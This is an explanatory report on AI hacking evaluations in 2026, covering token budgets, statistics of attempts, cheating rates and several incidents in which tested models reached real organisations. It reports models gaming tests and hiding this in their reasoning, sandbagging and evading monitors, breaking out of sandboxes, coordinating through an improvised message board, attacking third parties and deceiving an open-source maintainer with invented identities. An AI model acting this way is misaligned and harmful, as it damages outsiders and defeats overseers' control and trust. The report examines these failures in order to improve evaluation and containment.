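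Recent attacks support the emphasis on economics. The NCSC has reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. The attackers exploited known weaknesses, and the AI tools did not give them abilities that ordinary attackers lacked. But the attacks were faster, more persistent and cheaper. Adoption is therefore no longer as low as Lukošiūtė and Swanda found it in early 2025, though their explanation of why attackers adopt AI holds up well.

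The hardest range is therefore not necessarily the most realistic. For a company with old software and weak passwords, The Last Ones may be a better guide to the danger than Zero Energy, even though the strongest models do better on it. Zero Energy is more relevant to organisations that have hardened their networks and would otherwise assume they were safe.

Safeguards and monitoring still make it harder for an attacker to use the strongest models the way AISI did, but they are weaker protection for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the joint assessment. AISI's work suggests open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to six months, and Haigh expects models with hacking abilities like Astra's to be openly available during 2027.

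## When can a score be trusted?

A model that breaks into a test network by legitimate means has shown that it can do so. Failure is weaker evidence, because the tester may have given the model too few tokens, too few attempts or a poor harness, making it look less capable than it is. A model also sometimes reaches the goal by breaking the rules of the test, and if the tester doesn't notice, the score will usually overstate its ability.

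### What larger token budgets reveal

Testers cap the tokens, turns, time or money a model may spend on a task, both to control costs and to give every model the same conditions. Until late 2025 the caps seemed to matter little. Models lost track of what they had done or couldn't recover from a mistake, so longer runs mostly cost more without succeeding more often.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports that recent models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt on part of its private test set, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns on part of its own. AISI also used a compaction tool, which condenses the earlier part of a long run so that the model can keep working. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

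Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate in AISI's tests by about the same number of percentage points, so equal gains require increasingly large additions to the budget. If the pattern continued above the cap, repeating the gain made between 10 million and 50 million tokens would take a budget of 250 million. AISI acknowledges that it had too few runs to estimate success rates precisely and could not fully separate the model's contribution from the harness's.

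McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, analysed ten models' results on 71 of AISI's capture-the-flag tasks. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and learned whether it had succeeded but not how close it was. All ten were still improving at the cap, by this measure:

g = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log₁₀ 2

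Here y(cap) is the success rate at the full budget and y(cap/2) the rate at half of it, so g is the gain in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. McFadyen and colleagues counted a model as still improving if g was at least 1. That threshold is low, since with 355 attempts per model, two successes in the second half of the budget are enough to meet it. The result therefore shows that every model was still having some successes late in the budget, but not that a much larger budget would raise every score by a lot.

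Newer models solved more of the tasks, particularly the harder ones, and did so more consistently. A test with a small token budget can therefore underestimate a new model more than an old one. AISI's *More compute, more capability* expresses this as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for the tasks a model can complete at a given success rate. At an 80% success rate, the best models' horizon was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million.

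The budget also affects how fast AI appears to be improving. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives a doubling time of 40 to 50 days at the larger budget, compared with 67 to 91 days at the smaller one. These estimates depend on fitted curves, and actual progress was less smooth. Newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite.

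A fixed token cap stops a model on the longest tasks first. According to AISI, a model needs millions of tokens for a task that takes a person an hour, and billions for a week's work. No model completed The Last Ones until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens. Help Net Security reported that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million. If AISI had applied the 50-million cap from its earlier study, at least half of that model's 12 successes would probably have been failures.

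### How much should a tester spend?

Labs can afford large token budgets, at least for single tasks. At 50 million tokens, AISI's attempts cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At the average price, giving one model five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550. Irregular's attempts ranged from under $1 for easy challenges to nearly $100 for some of the hardest. Long network attacks cost more and take more time.

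McFadyen and colleagues point out that results at high token budgets are informative about well-resourced attackers, and results at low budgets about people with little to spend. They recommend reporting the whole curve of success rate against tokens, which would let readers choose the budget that fits the attacker they are worried about and see whether the success rate was still rising when the test stopped.

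Irregular proposes another measure, cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. If attempts cost $10 each and one in ten succeeds, each success costs $100. Cost per success is high when the token budget is very small, because the model rarely succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra tokens only prolong attempts that will fail. The lowest point is useful for judging whether an attack would be profitable. But it is a poor place to stop a test of maximum ability, since a state-backed attacker might pay ten times as much for a success that the model can't achieve on a smaller budget.

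More tokens don't improve scores on every test. On HealthBench, a medical test that McFadyen and colleagues used for comparison, every model's score levelled off within the usual token budget. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work. A model can often do this when hacking, because it can run an exploit and see whether it works.

Even a flat curve does not prove that a model has reached its limit. On The Last Ones, both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview levelled off within 100 million tokens. Sonnet 4.5 seems to have been unable to get much further, while Mythos Preview was already completing most of the attack. A curve can also flatten because of a time limit or because the harness handles a long history badly. Booz Allen found that a harness made Claude Sonnet a rival to Mythos, which is a reason not to treat a result from one set-up as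 a limit. A failure is much stronger evidence of a limit if the success rate has stopped rising under several set-ups.

### How many attempts are enough?

A tester can spend a budget on one long attempt or on several shorter ones. The chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance of success in each attempt. If p is 10%, a tester who tries once will miss the model's ability nine times out of ten, but the chance of seeing at least one success rises to 41% with five attempts, 65% with ten and 90% with 22.

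The formula works for a single task but can be badly misleading when p is an average over many tasks. Suppose a model always solves the same 10% of tasks and never solves the others. Its average success rate is 10%, and it would still solve only 10% of the tasks if it had ten attempts at each. If it instead had a 10% chance on every task, it would solve about 65% of them in ten attempts. Testers need to publish results for each task, or at least the share of tasks solved at each number of attempts.

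Several short attempts may also not be a good substitute for one long attempt. In tests where the model works in an environment that changes as it acts, McFadyen and colleagues found that dividing a budget among parallel attempts brought the weakest gains. They didn't run this comparison on the hacking tasks, but the finding plausibly applies to a network attack, because each new attempt has to rediscover the network.

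Small numbers of attempts leave large uncertainty. The Wilson interval gives a range of true success rates that are compatible with a result. For an observed rate r in n attempts, its limits are:

(r + z²/2n ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

At 95% confidence, z is 1.96, and three successes in 10 attempts give a range of about 11% to 60%. The earlier range of 7% to 65% for the same result comes from a more cautious method, the Clopper–Pearson interval. With either method, the model might fail nearly nine times out of ten or succeed more than half the time.

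Such wide ranges make it hard to rank models. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and the later version of Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. The Wilson range for 6 of 10 is about 31% to 83%, which overlaps heavily with the range for 3 of 10. If two equally good models made 10 attempts each and succeeded nine times in total, a gap at least this large would appear more than a third of the time. The results are good evidence that both models can complete The Last Ones, but weak evidence that Mythos Preview is better at it.

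Zero successes can be the most misleading result. If the true success rate is p, the chance of seeing no successes in n attempts is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound of about 3/n at 95% confidence. For 10 attempts, the exact bound is 26% (the approximation gives 30%). A tester would need about 300 attempts without a success to show that the rate on a task is below 1%. The same reasoning applies to perfect scores. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs of Zero Energy, which is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 22%.

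The right number of attempts depends on the decision. If one success would put a model over a threshold, the tester can stop as soon as a legitimate one appears. A lab needs many more attempts to claim that a model is safe because it fails. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that continues testing where results are uncertain and stops where they are precise or stable enough. This is a sensible way to divide a limited budget, provided the tester sets the stopping rule in advance and counts every attempt.

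### How often do models break the rules?

All of these calculations assume that a recorded success is genuine. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported how often five models tried to cheat on its hacking tests. AISI counted it as cheating when a model went outside a task's scope or broke its rules to reach the goal by a route the task shouldn't permit. The label doesn't imply that the model meant to deceive anyone. AISI did not prompt any of the models to cheat.

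The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The Wilson range for GPT-5.4 is about 11% to 18%. If the other models had a similar number of runs, the differences among the three OpenAI models could easily be due to chance, but the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview probably isn't. AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less often, and it thinks the way a developer trains a model matters a great deal.

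These rates are lower bounds because AISI used another language model to monitor each run, and it could miss cases of cheating. AISI improved the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against examples of cheating that people had identified. If the monitor caught 80% of the runs with cheating and raised no false alarms, GPT-5.4's true total would be about 84 runs, or nearly 18%.

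A tester also cannot simply subtract these rates from a score, because they count attempts to cheat, many of which may have failed. Suppose a model solves 40% of its tasks legitimately and gets the flag by cheating in another 14%. Its score is 54% if every flag counts and 40% if the cheating runs count as failures. The 40% may be too low, because the model might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on if there had been no shortcut. Its real ability lies somewhere between the two scores, and the results alone don't show where.

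### One model, three time horizons

METR encountered this problem in June 2026 when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. It was trying to estimate the model's 50% time horizon. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains, this is the human completion time of tasks that the model completes half the time, not how long the model can keep running. METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same type of harness. It calculated the horizon in three ways:

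| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

All three estimates describe the same model, but the highest is at least 24 times the lowest. Counting cheating as either failure or success requires an assumption about whether the model could have solved those tasks legitimately. Discarding the attempts avoids that assumption, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time human work.

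The standard estimate is 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours, and both other estimates fall outside that interval. The interval covers uncertainty within one scoring method, not uncertainty about which method is right. A lab that published only the standard estimate and its interval would report its calculation accurately but leave out the largest source of doubt.

METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol's abilities were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models, and that Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, so the evidence came largely from outside the test. The conclusion may well be right, but the trend would be a poor guide if a model had improved unusually fast, which is when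 testers most need a reliable score.

METR also believes that a harness's prompts and a task's exact wording can affect how often models cheat. Two testers could therefore get different scores from the same model because one wrote clearer rules. To repeat a test, the second tester needs the first tester's instructions and scoring method.

### Attacks that nobody requested

AISI has also tested how models behave when the rules are ambiguous. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Astra completed a supply-chain attack, unasked, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. The attacks ran entirely in a simulation without internet access. AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity, so ordinary customers would not see these rates. AISI also first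 gave Astra a summary of earlier failed attempts (Punto Informatico, *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*), so the rates apply to a model that is already stuck.

Clearer instructions helped, but not enough. After AISI rewrote the rules to say that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, Astra still occasionally carried out a complete attack on a simulated outside target. Astra also often asked for permission, which neither older model ever did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The bad reply could explain some of these cases, but it doesn't explain the attacks that continued after AISI had made the scope explicit.

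Other tests of Astra produced very different rates of rule-breaking. A forum post, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, cites an AISI evaluation in which Astra took malicious actions in up to 12% of cases when it was ambiguous whether internet access was in scope. In OpenAI's own behavioral test, the rate was zero. The tests put the model in different situations, so the results don't necessarily conflict, but no single result can serve as Astra's overall rate. OpenAI acknowledged this in September, when it added to its system card that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

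AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of its results, because Astra may have behaved differently after noticing signs that its surroundings were not real. The direction of the error is unclear, since a model might attack more freely if it concludes that nobody can be harmed, or behave better if it concludes that someone is grading it. The first explanation can't account for everything. AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed that models took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine test in July 2026.

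### What transcript review can repair

A transcript records a model's commands, their output and any reasoning the model wrote down. Reviewers can use it to remove false successes from a score. AISI manually reviews transcripts for all its published capability evaluations and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated the results.

Reviewers can also find scores that are too low. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a case study of 6,390 test transcripts in which staff found refusals and faults in the use of tools. Either problem can make a capable model look incapable, and without a review the run would look like an ordinary failure. A tester who finds the problem can repair the tool or obtain a version of the model that refuses less, then run the task again.

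The length of transcripts is a serious obstacle to reviewing them. In that case study, many ran to the equivalent of dozens of pages, and runs with tens of millions of tokens can produce far longer ones. Automated monitors can select suspicious passages, but the review then depends on what they flag. AISI has released two tools that help, Inspect Scout for analysing transcripts and Transect for following a model's work and checking an interpretation against the record. It also warns that pressure to move quickly could make it hard for outside evaluators to do the checks needed for high confidence.

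Asking the model whether it cheated is not a reliable alternative. In AISI's study, models didn't consistently acknowledge their cheating when questioned, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't reveal it either. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7, which adjusts how much it writes for each action, produced no reasoning in 87% of cheating cases, and that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the unauthorized action in 40%. A reviewer can still see what the model did from the commands in the transcript, but when a rule is ambiguous, it is harder to tell whether the model misunderstood it or broke it deliberately.

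Written reasoning may become even less useful to reviewers in future. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* acknowledges that Astra-class models could evade the company's reasoning monitors under adversarial conditions. The evidence so far comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade them, so it shows that the model can do this more than that it tends to. Deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, would be particularly hard to detect in a hacking test because a convincing fake failure looks like a real one, and a larger token budget would not correct the score. MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra's System Card Reveals Real Alignment Red Flags*, a software vendor's summary of OpenAI's card, lists covert sandbagging among the documented behaviors.

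Even a perfect review can establish only what happened in the runs that took place. It can't show what a model would have done with another 50 million tokens, or whether it would have solved a task without cheating. METR had identified Sol's cheating attempts and still arrived at three incompatible estimates for the model. To find out what a model can do without cheating, a tester has to remove the shortcut and run the task again, which is hard to fit into the two or three days that Irregular usually has before a release.

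## Why did cyber tests reach real organisations in 2026?

In 2026, AI models attacked real organisations during tests of their hacking ability. They reached those organisations in three ways. In tests that Irregular built for several labs, a mistake left supposedly closed environments connected to the internet. At OpenAI, models broke out of an environment that had no direct internet connection. UK AISI deliberately gave models internet access, and some misused it. In every case, the filters that normally block cyberattacks were off, so protecting outsiders depended mostly on the test environment.

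### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, the benchmark of known vulnerabilities. The agents got online by exploiting previously unknown flaws in an internal service that supplied them with software packages. They then looked for the test's answers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An internal research model, similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and never meant for release, did most of this, and Sol played a smaller part.

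According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, between 11 and 13 July agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, accessed limited internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took over an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal, and misused an account at another service, which OpenAI does not name.

The agents did all this to pass the test. They were supposed to work separately, but they had improvised a message board, so a discovery in one run could help all the others. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93% of the tasks they discussed there were among the 198, out of 898, that its models had never solved. Most agents already had the correct flag by cheating, but they continued because they had read that the benchmark's grader also checks how a model found the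 flag. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so breaking into Hugging Face could not have raised their scores.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. On 16 July, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system but did not say whose it was. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July an alert about OpenAI's own systems started an investigation, and on 20 July, nine days after the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, staff connected the alert to the intrusion.

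OpenAI had also had earlier warnings:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw agents getting online when they shouldn't have.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.
- On 5 July, after the agents' activity had crashed the package service, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. They removed the access, blocked the known flaws and resumed cyber tests on 7 July. The agents were online again the next day.

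Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI says the leaders handling the July response did not know about the message board or understand its significance, and it concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. The flaw that the agents used on 8 July was new, so fixing the old one could not have stopped them. But by then OpenAI had good evidence that its agents were attacking the service that stood between them and the internet, and it restarted the tests within two days.

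### The Irregular environments

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. It found three incidents, in six runs, all involving environments from Irregular. The prompts had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, which was false because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

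The incident that later involved other labs began when Irregular invented a company name that matched a little-known real domain. The name was for a scenario in which a malicious employee tries to get into a medium-sized company's database. Irregular normally checks that such names are not in use, but it missed this domain. In most runs, models attacked the simulated company as intended. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its simulated target, found the real company online and broke in. It obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In a September follow-up, Anthropic disclosed that the model had also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, which the July account had not mentioned.

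In a different scenario, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, Python's public package registry. PyPI removed it within about an hour, but by then 15 outside systems had installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security vendors that scan new packages for malware. One vendor's scanner leaked login details, which the model used to get into the vendor's database. In the remaining incident, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded the company was real.

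Anthropic's first search had missed some transcripts. While collecting material for METR in August, staff found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it could not abort its task. That brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking, and found nothing else as serious.

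Other customers of Irregular had the same problem. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August that its models had exploited a basic weakness in a real website that shared the fictional company's name, then found and used login details for the site. Meta confirmed that one of its models had gained internet access through an evaluator's misconfiguration and exploited a weakness at another company. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence*, Meta had not published a full account or confirmed a press report that the model also altered the company's internal environment.

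ComplexDiscovery also discusses a test in which Moonshot's Kimi K3 cheated but did not break into an outside organisation. Frontier Security, a US testing firm, had left the code-sharing site GitHub reachable so that the test machine could maintain its software. These network permissions were too broad, and Kimi K3 used them to download the benchmark and read the answers.

### UK AISI's open connection

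AISI's incident happened while it was comparing an existing cyber range with a new one. It ran seven models 122 times in all, with internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. In 10 of those runs, AISI found 19 actions outside the scope of the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. AISI found none by the other five models.

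In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to pressure one of them. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. Mythos 5 also sent files and messages to real people, and left public notes offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found the notes and reused the accounts. One of Sol's two actions also involved an access token that another lab's agent had left in public.

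AISI's investigation found no resulting harm, but AISI admits that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being alert. A technical barrier would have been more reliable than an unpaid maintainer's suspicion, particularly against a model that is better at deceiving people.

### How the cases compare

| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic's models at Irregular | OpenAI's and Meta's models at Irregular | UK AISI |
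|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended internet access | None, except software packages through an internal service | None | None | Open, for downloading tools |
| Cause | Breakout through unknown flaws | Environment connected by mistake | Environment connected by mistake | Misuse of access that AISI had given |
| Who noticed | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Anthropic, reviewing old transcripts | Irregular told OpenAI; not stated for Meta | AISI's security monitoring |
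| Time to notice | Nine days until OpenAI made the connection | About three months for the oldest of the first three incidents; about seven for the January one | Not stated | Up to three days |
| Who was harmed | Hugging Face; users of two other services | Three organisations, and others in the January incident | The owner of the real website; a company that Meta does not name | No harm found, though models targeted real people |
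| What was published | Notice on 21 July; technical report and independent review on 26 August | Report on 30 July; follow-up and one full transcript in September | OpenAI: short account on 4 August. Meta: statements to the press | Summary and technical report in August; study of the model's behavior in October |

AISI was by far the quickest to notice. The newsletter post *Look at Them, Dancing* says its alert came about 12 hours after the evaluation ended. But AISI dates the first unsanctioned behavior to 25 July and the alert to 28 July, so some of the activity may have gone unnoticed for up to three days. AISI stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not detected the attacks, so testers cannot count on victims to tell them.

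### Why the rates don't compare

Anthropic's first count was six runs in 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. AISI's was 10 in 122, or about 1 in 12. AISI's rate was nearly 2,000 times as high, but it would be badly wrong to conclude that its tests were that much more dangerous.

Anthropic counted runs in which Claude gained unauthorized access to real systems, while AISI counted runs with any action outside the test's scope, including failed attempts. AISI says the most serious attempts failed, so its count might be close to zero under Anthropic's rule.

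AISI and Anthropic also counted different kinds of runs. AISI's 122 runs were all attempts at one kind of difficult challenge, with internet access throughout. Anthropic's 141,006 runs covered many tests, and a model has little need to look outside the test environment if it can solve the task inside it. For a fair comparison, Anthropic would need to publish how many runs used the misconfigured scenarios and how often the model got stuck in those runs.

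The measured rate of incidents depends heavily on how many transcripts are searched. After Anthropic's later search, the count stood at seven runs in about 481 million transcripts, or about 1 in 69 million. The number of known incidents had risen, but the rate had fallen almost 3,000-fold because Anthropic had searched a much larger collection.

AISI's overall rate depends on which models it tested. Mythos 5 acted outside the scope in 21% of its runs and Sol in 3%, so the rate would have been much higher if AISI had tested only Mythos 5. Some agents also used what others had left behind, so the runs weren't independent and the usual confidence intervals are unreliable.

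### One fault or many incidents?

Irregular says that its customers' disclosures concern the same underlying issue, from a single evaluation scenario, and are "not materially separate incidents". This is partly fair, because different models attacked the same real domain. Adding up the labs' announcements could therefore count one mistake, and perhaps one victim, several times.

However, Anthropic's first three incidents happened in three different scenarios. Irregular's account fits this if its "single scenario" means only the one with the unlucky name, which is the main focus of its post-mortem. The post-mortem would then leave the malicious package and the scan of 9,000 targets largely unexplained. The post-mortem also came out on 14 August, before Anthropic disclosed the January incident.

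The strongest criticism of Irregular is that it did not publish the total number of incidents. It reported a rate of fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, but not how many simulations it ran. That rate would mean fewer than 10 incidents in 100,000 simulations, or fewer than 100 in a million. The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026) reports that Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, accused the firm of "marketing spin" and of wording that made several compromises sound like one. The article contrasts Irregular's disclosure with that of AISI, which published the number of runs, how many were affected and the number of actions.

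Irregular had some reasons for caution, since its audit was still under way and it had waited for its customers to finish their own disclosures. But it could have given a provisional total without naming a customer or a victim. Its statement that it had no evidence of a breach of customers' systems is also easy to misread, because its customers are the AI labs, not the companies the models attacked.

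### Were the models at fault?

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. Claude had been told it had no internet access, and Anthropic said the model therefore reasonably mistook real systems for part of the exercise. Irregular went further, doubting that its incident showed anything notable about any particular model's capabilities or behavior.

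By September, Anthropic had changed its mind and believed that its models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. Its experiments on the malicious-package run support this. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from that run separately, and they judged 79% of it to be evidence of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly said so for only about 1% of its actions.

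Anthropic also restarted the run from chosen points with altered evidence. When it added stronger signs that the target was real, just before the model committed to uploading the package, the share of reruns in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. The model still took actions outside the test environment in about 45% of reruns, roughly as often as before. It abandoned its original route only when the output included an explicit statement that the target was a live host on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of reruns.

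These experiments are limited because Anthropic relied on other AI models to grade many of the answers, and because a rerun that starts partway through keeps the bad decisions made before that point. Still, they make it unlikely that the model acted as it did only because it was misinformed. In a simulated version of the task, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5 also carried out most of the unsanctioned actions at AISI, where nobody had told it that the internet was fake. AISI found mixed evidence on whether the model knew it was acting in the real world.

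The research model stopped by itself, but this is weaker evidence of good behavior than it first appeared. In July, Anthropic saw the stop as a reason for cautious optimism. When Anthropic later reran the model from points in the same transcript, the model usually continued the attack.

Irregular is probably right about capability, since the models used basic techniques to get into the real company, which lacked common protections. It is less convincing about behavior because, although the open connection made the attacks possible, models differed greatly in how readily they exploited such an opening.

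### What the set-up and oversight lacked

Neither Anthropic nor Irregular confirmed that the machines were offline before the tests began. Trying to reach an outside website could have revealed that they were connected. The same check would have passed at OpenAI, where network controls did block direct access, and AISI would have learned nothing new from it. Testers therefore need to know which kind of failure they are guarding against.

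The prompts did not set clear limits on what the models could attack. Anthropic's did not specify which systems were in scope. AISI's listed the networks that the models could attack and some that they couldn't, but gave no rules for using the internet. Better instructions would probably have helped, but only for a short time. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 of the scope immediately before its next action, the model stopped in 90% of reruns, compared with only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so an instruction at the start could easily lose its effect.

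In most of the cases, the task was blocked or seemed impossible. OpenAI's agents concentrated on tasks that no OpenAI model had solved. Opus 4.7 and the research model could not reach their intended targets, and Opus 4.6 could not abort. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. This can't be the whole explanation, because AISI saw similar behaviour in runs where the agent had everything it needed. But testers can check beforehand that a task has a legitimate solution, and let the model end a run without finding one.

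**Hacking tests need monitoring designed for them.** AISI's alert came from general security monitoring, which detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Anthropic and Irregular found their incidents only by reviewing old records. Irregular points out that much of the legitimate activity in a hacking test looks like an attack, so ordinary tools flag it too, and that its own incidents usually came hundreds of turns into a run. To distinguish an attack on the simulated company from one on a real company, a monitor needs information about what belongs to the test. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes a warning from Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, that detection after the fact will not be enough.

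Better monitoring alone might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's tools did raise alerts, on 27 June and 5 July. The people who decided whether to resume the evaluation had not received the information about the message board. A rule to halt the evaluation at any sign of agents leaving their environment, and to resume only once someone had explained it, would have taken that decision away from on-call staff.

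**Outdated risk assessments.** AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier, weaker models and admits that it did not revisit the decision quickly enough. OpenAI likewise based its controls on its understanding of the threat at the time. Its first disclosure described the environment as "highly isolated", although the agents had already escaped it more than once.

*Look at Them, Dancing* offers the comforting explanation that the labs may just be bad at cybersecurity and could learn from people who are good at it. The Irregular incidents and OpenAI's ignored alerts fit that explanation well. The breakout fits it less well, because the agents found several flaws that neither OpenAI nor the software's maker knew about. Irregular expects that better use of existing safeguards could prevent most incidents like its own, but warns that this may stop being true as models improve.

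## How are tests kept contained now?

Since July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and UK AISI have restricted models' internet access and begun monitoring far more of their tests live. Irregular has promised better checks and more review, but still says some tests need the internet. Nearly all the evidence that the new measures work comes from the organisations that adopted them.

### What each tester changed

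Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment. It had paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models, and briefly its own evaluations, and restarted both under new rules. Every organisation that tests Anthropic's unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards must now commit to a set of practices that Anthropic says it also follows. By default, a test environment may have only one outside connection, to the interface through which the model runs.

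OpenAI made broader changes. After the attack on Hugging Face, it stopped running frontier models on its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then decided case by case what could resume. In August, OpenAI said its new network controls were designed so that one compromised component would not open a route to the internet. On 20 September, a model in training got out through a mistake in the settings of DNS, the system that translates web names into network addresses. OpenAI paused frontier training again and resumed on 1 October. OpenAI said on 18 November that it now cuts the whole research cluster off from the internet, in addition to isolating each task.

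UK AISI had promised to tighten internet controls, use live monitoring and reassess how it designs its evaluations. On 1 October, AISI reported that it had done all three, with support from the NCSC. It described this as the first phase of the work and resumed most of its evaluations.

Most of Irregular's changes were still plans when it announced them in August. It intends to document each challenge's set-up and assumptions and agree them with the customer. It also wants to recheck fictional names before every run, because someone could register a matching web domain after the firm has written the scenario. Irregular also promised a white paper on running cyber evaluations securely. On 3 November the paper was still in preparation and had no publication date, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026).

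| | Anthropic | OpenAI | UK AISI | Irregular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet default | None; exceptions agreed with the outside tester | None in frontier training; considered unnecessary for "most evaluation" | Tighter controls; Zero Energy ran offline | Controlled access where a scenario needs it |
| Check before the run | Confirm that the environment is sealed, have the model try to escape, confirm that the task is solvable | Safety review at each stage, informed by attacks on its own containment | Reassessed the design of tests and environments | Planned: agree the set-up with the customer and recheck names |
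| Live monitoring | Reasoning, actions and network activity | All frontier training runs that use reinforcement learning, and all evaluations | In place since the July incident | Improvements under way |
| Power to stop | Software blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person | Staff must pause a run if they can't rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes | Staff stopped the July runs within an hour of the alert | No stopping rule published in August |
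| Later review | Automated scans of past transcripts | AI investigators can read a whole transcript | Manual review for published capability results | More manual review |
| Public reporting | Incident reports, one full transcript, rules for partners | Technical report and updates on safeguards | Incident report and progress update | Post-mortem without a total; white paper promised |

### Checking the environment first

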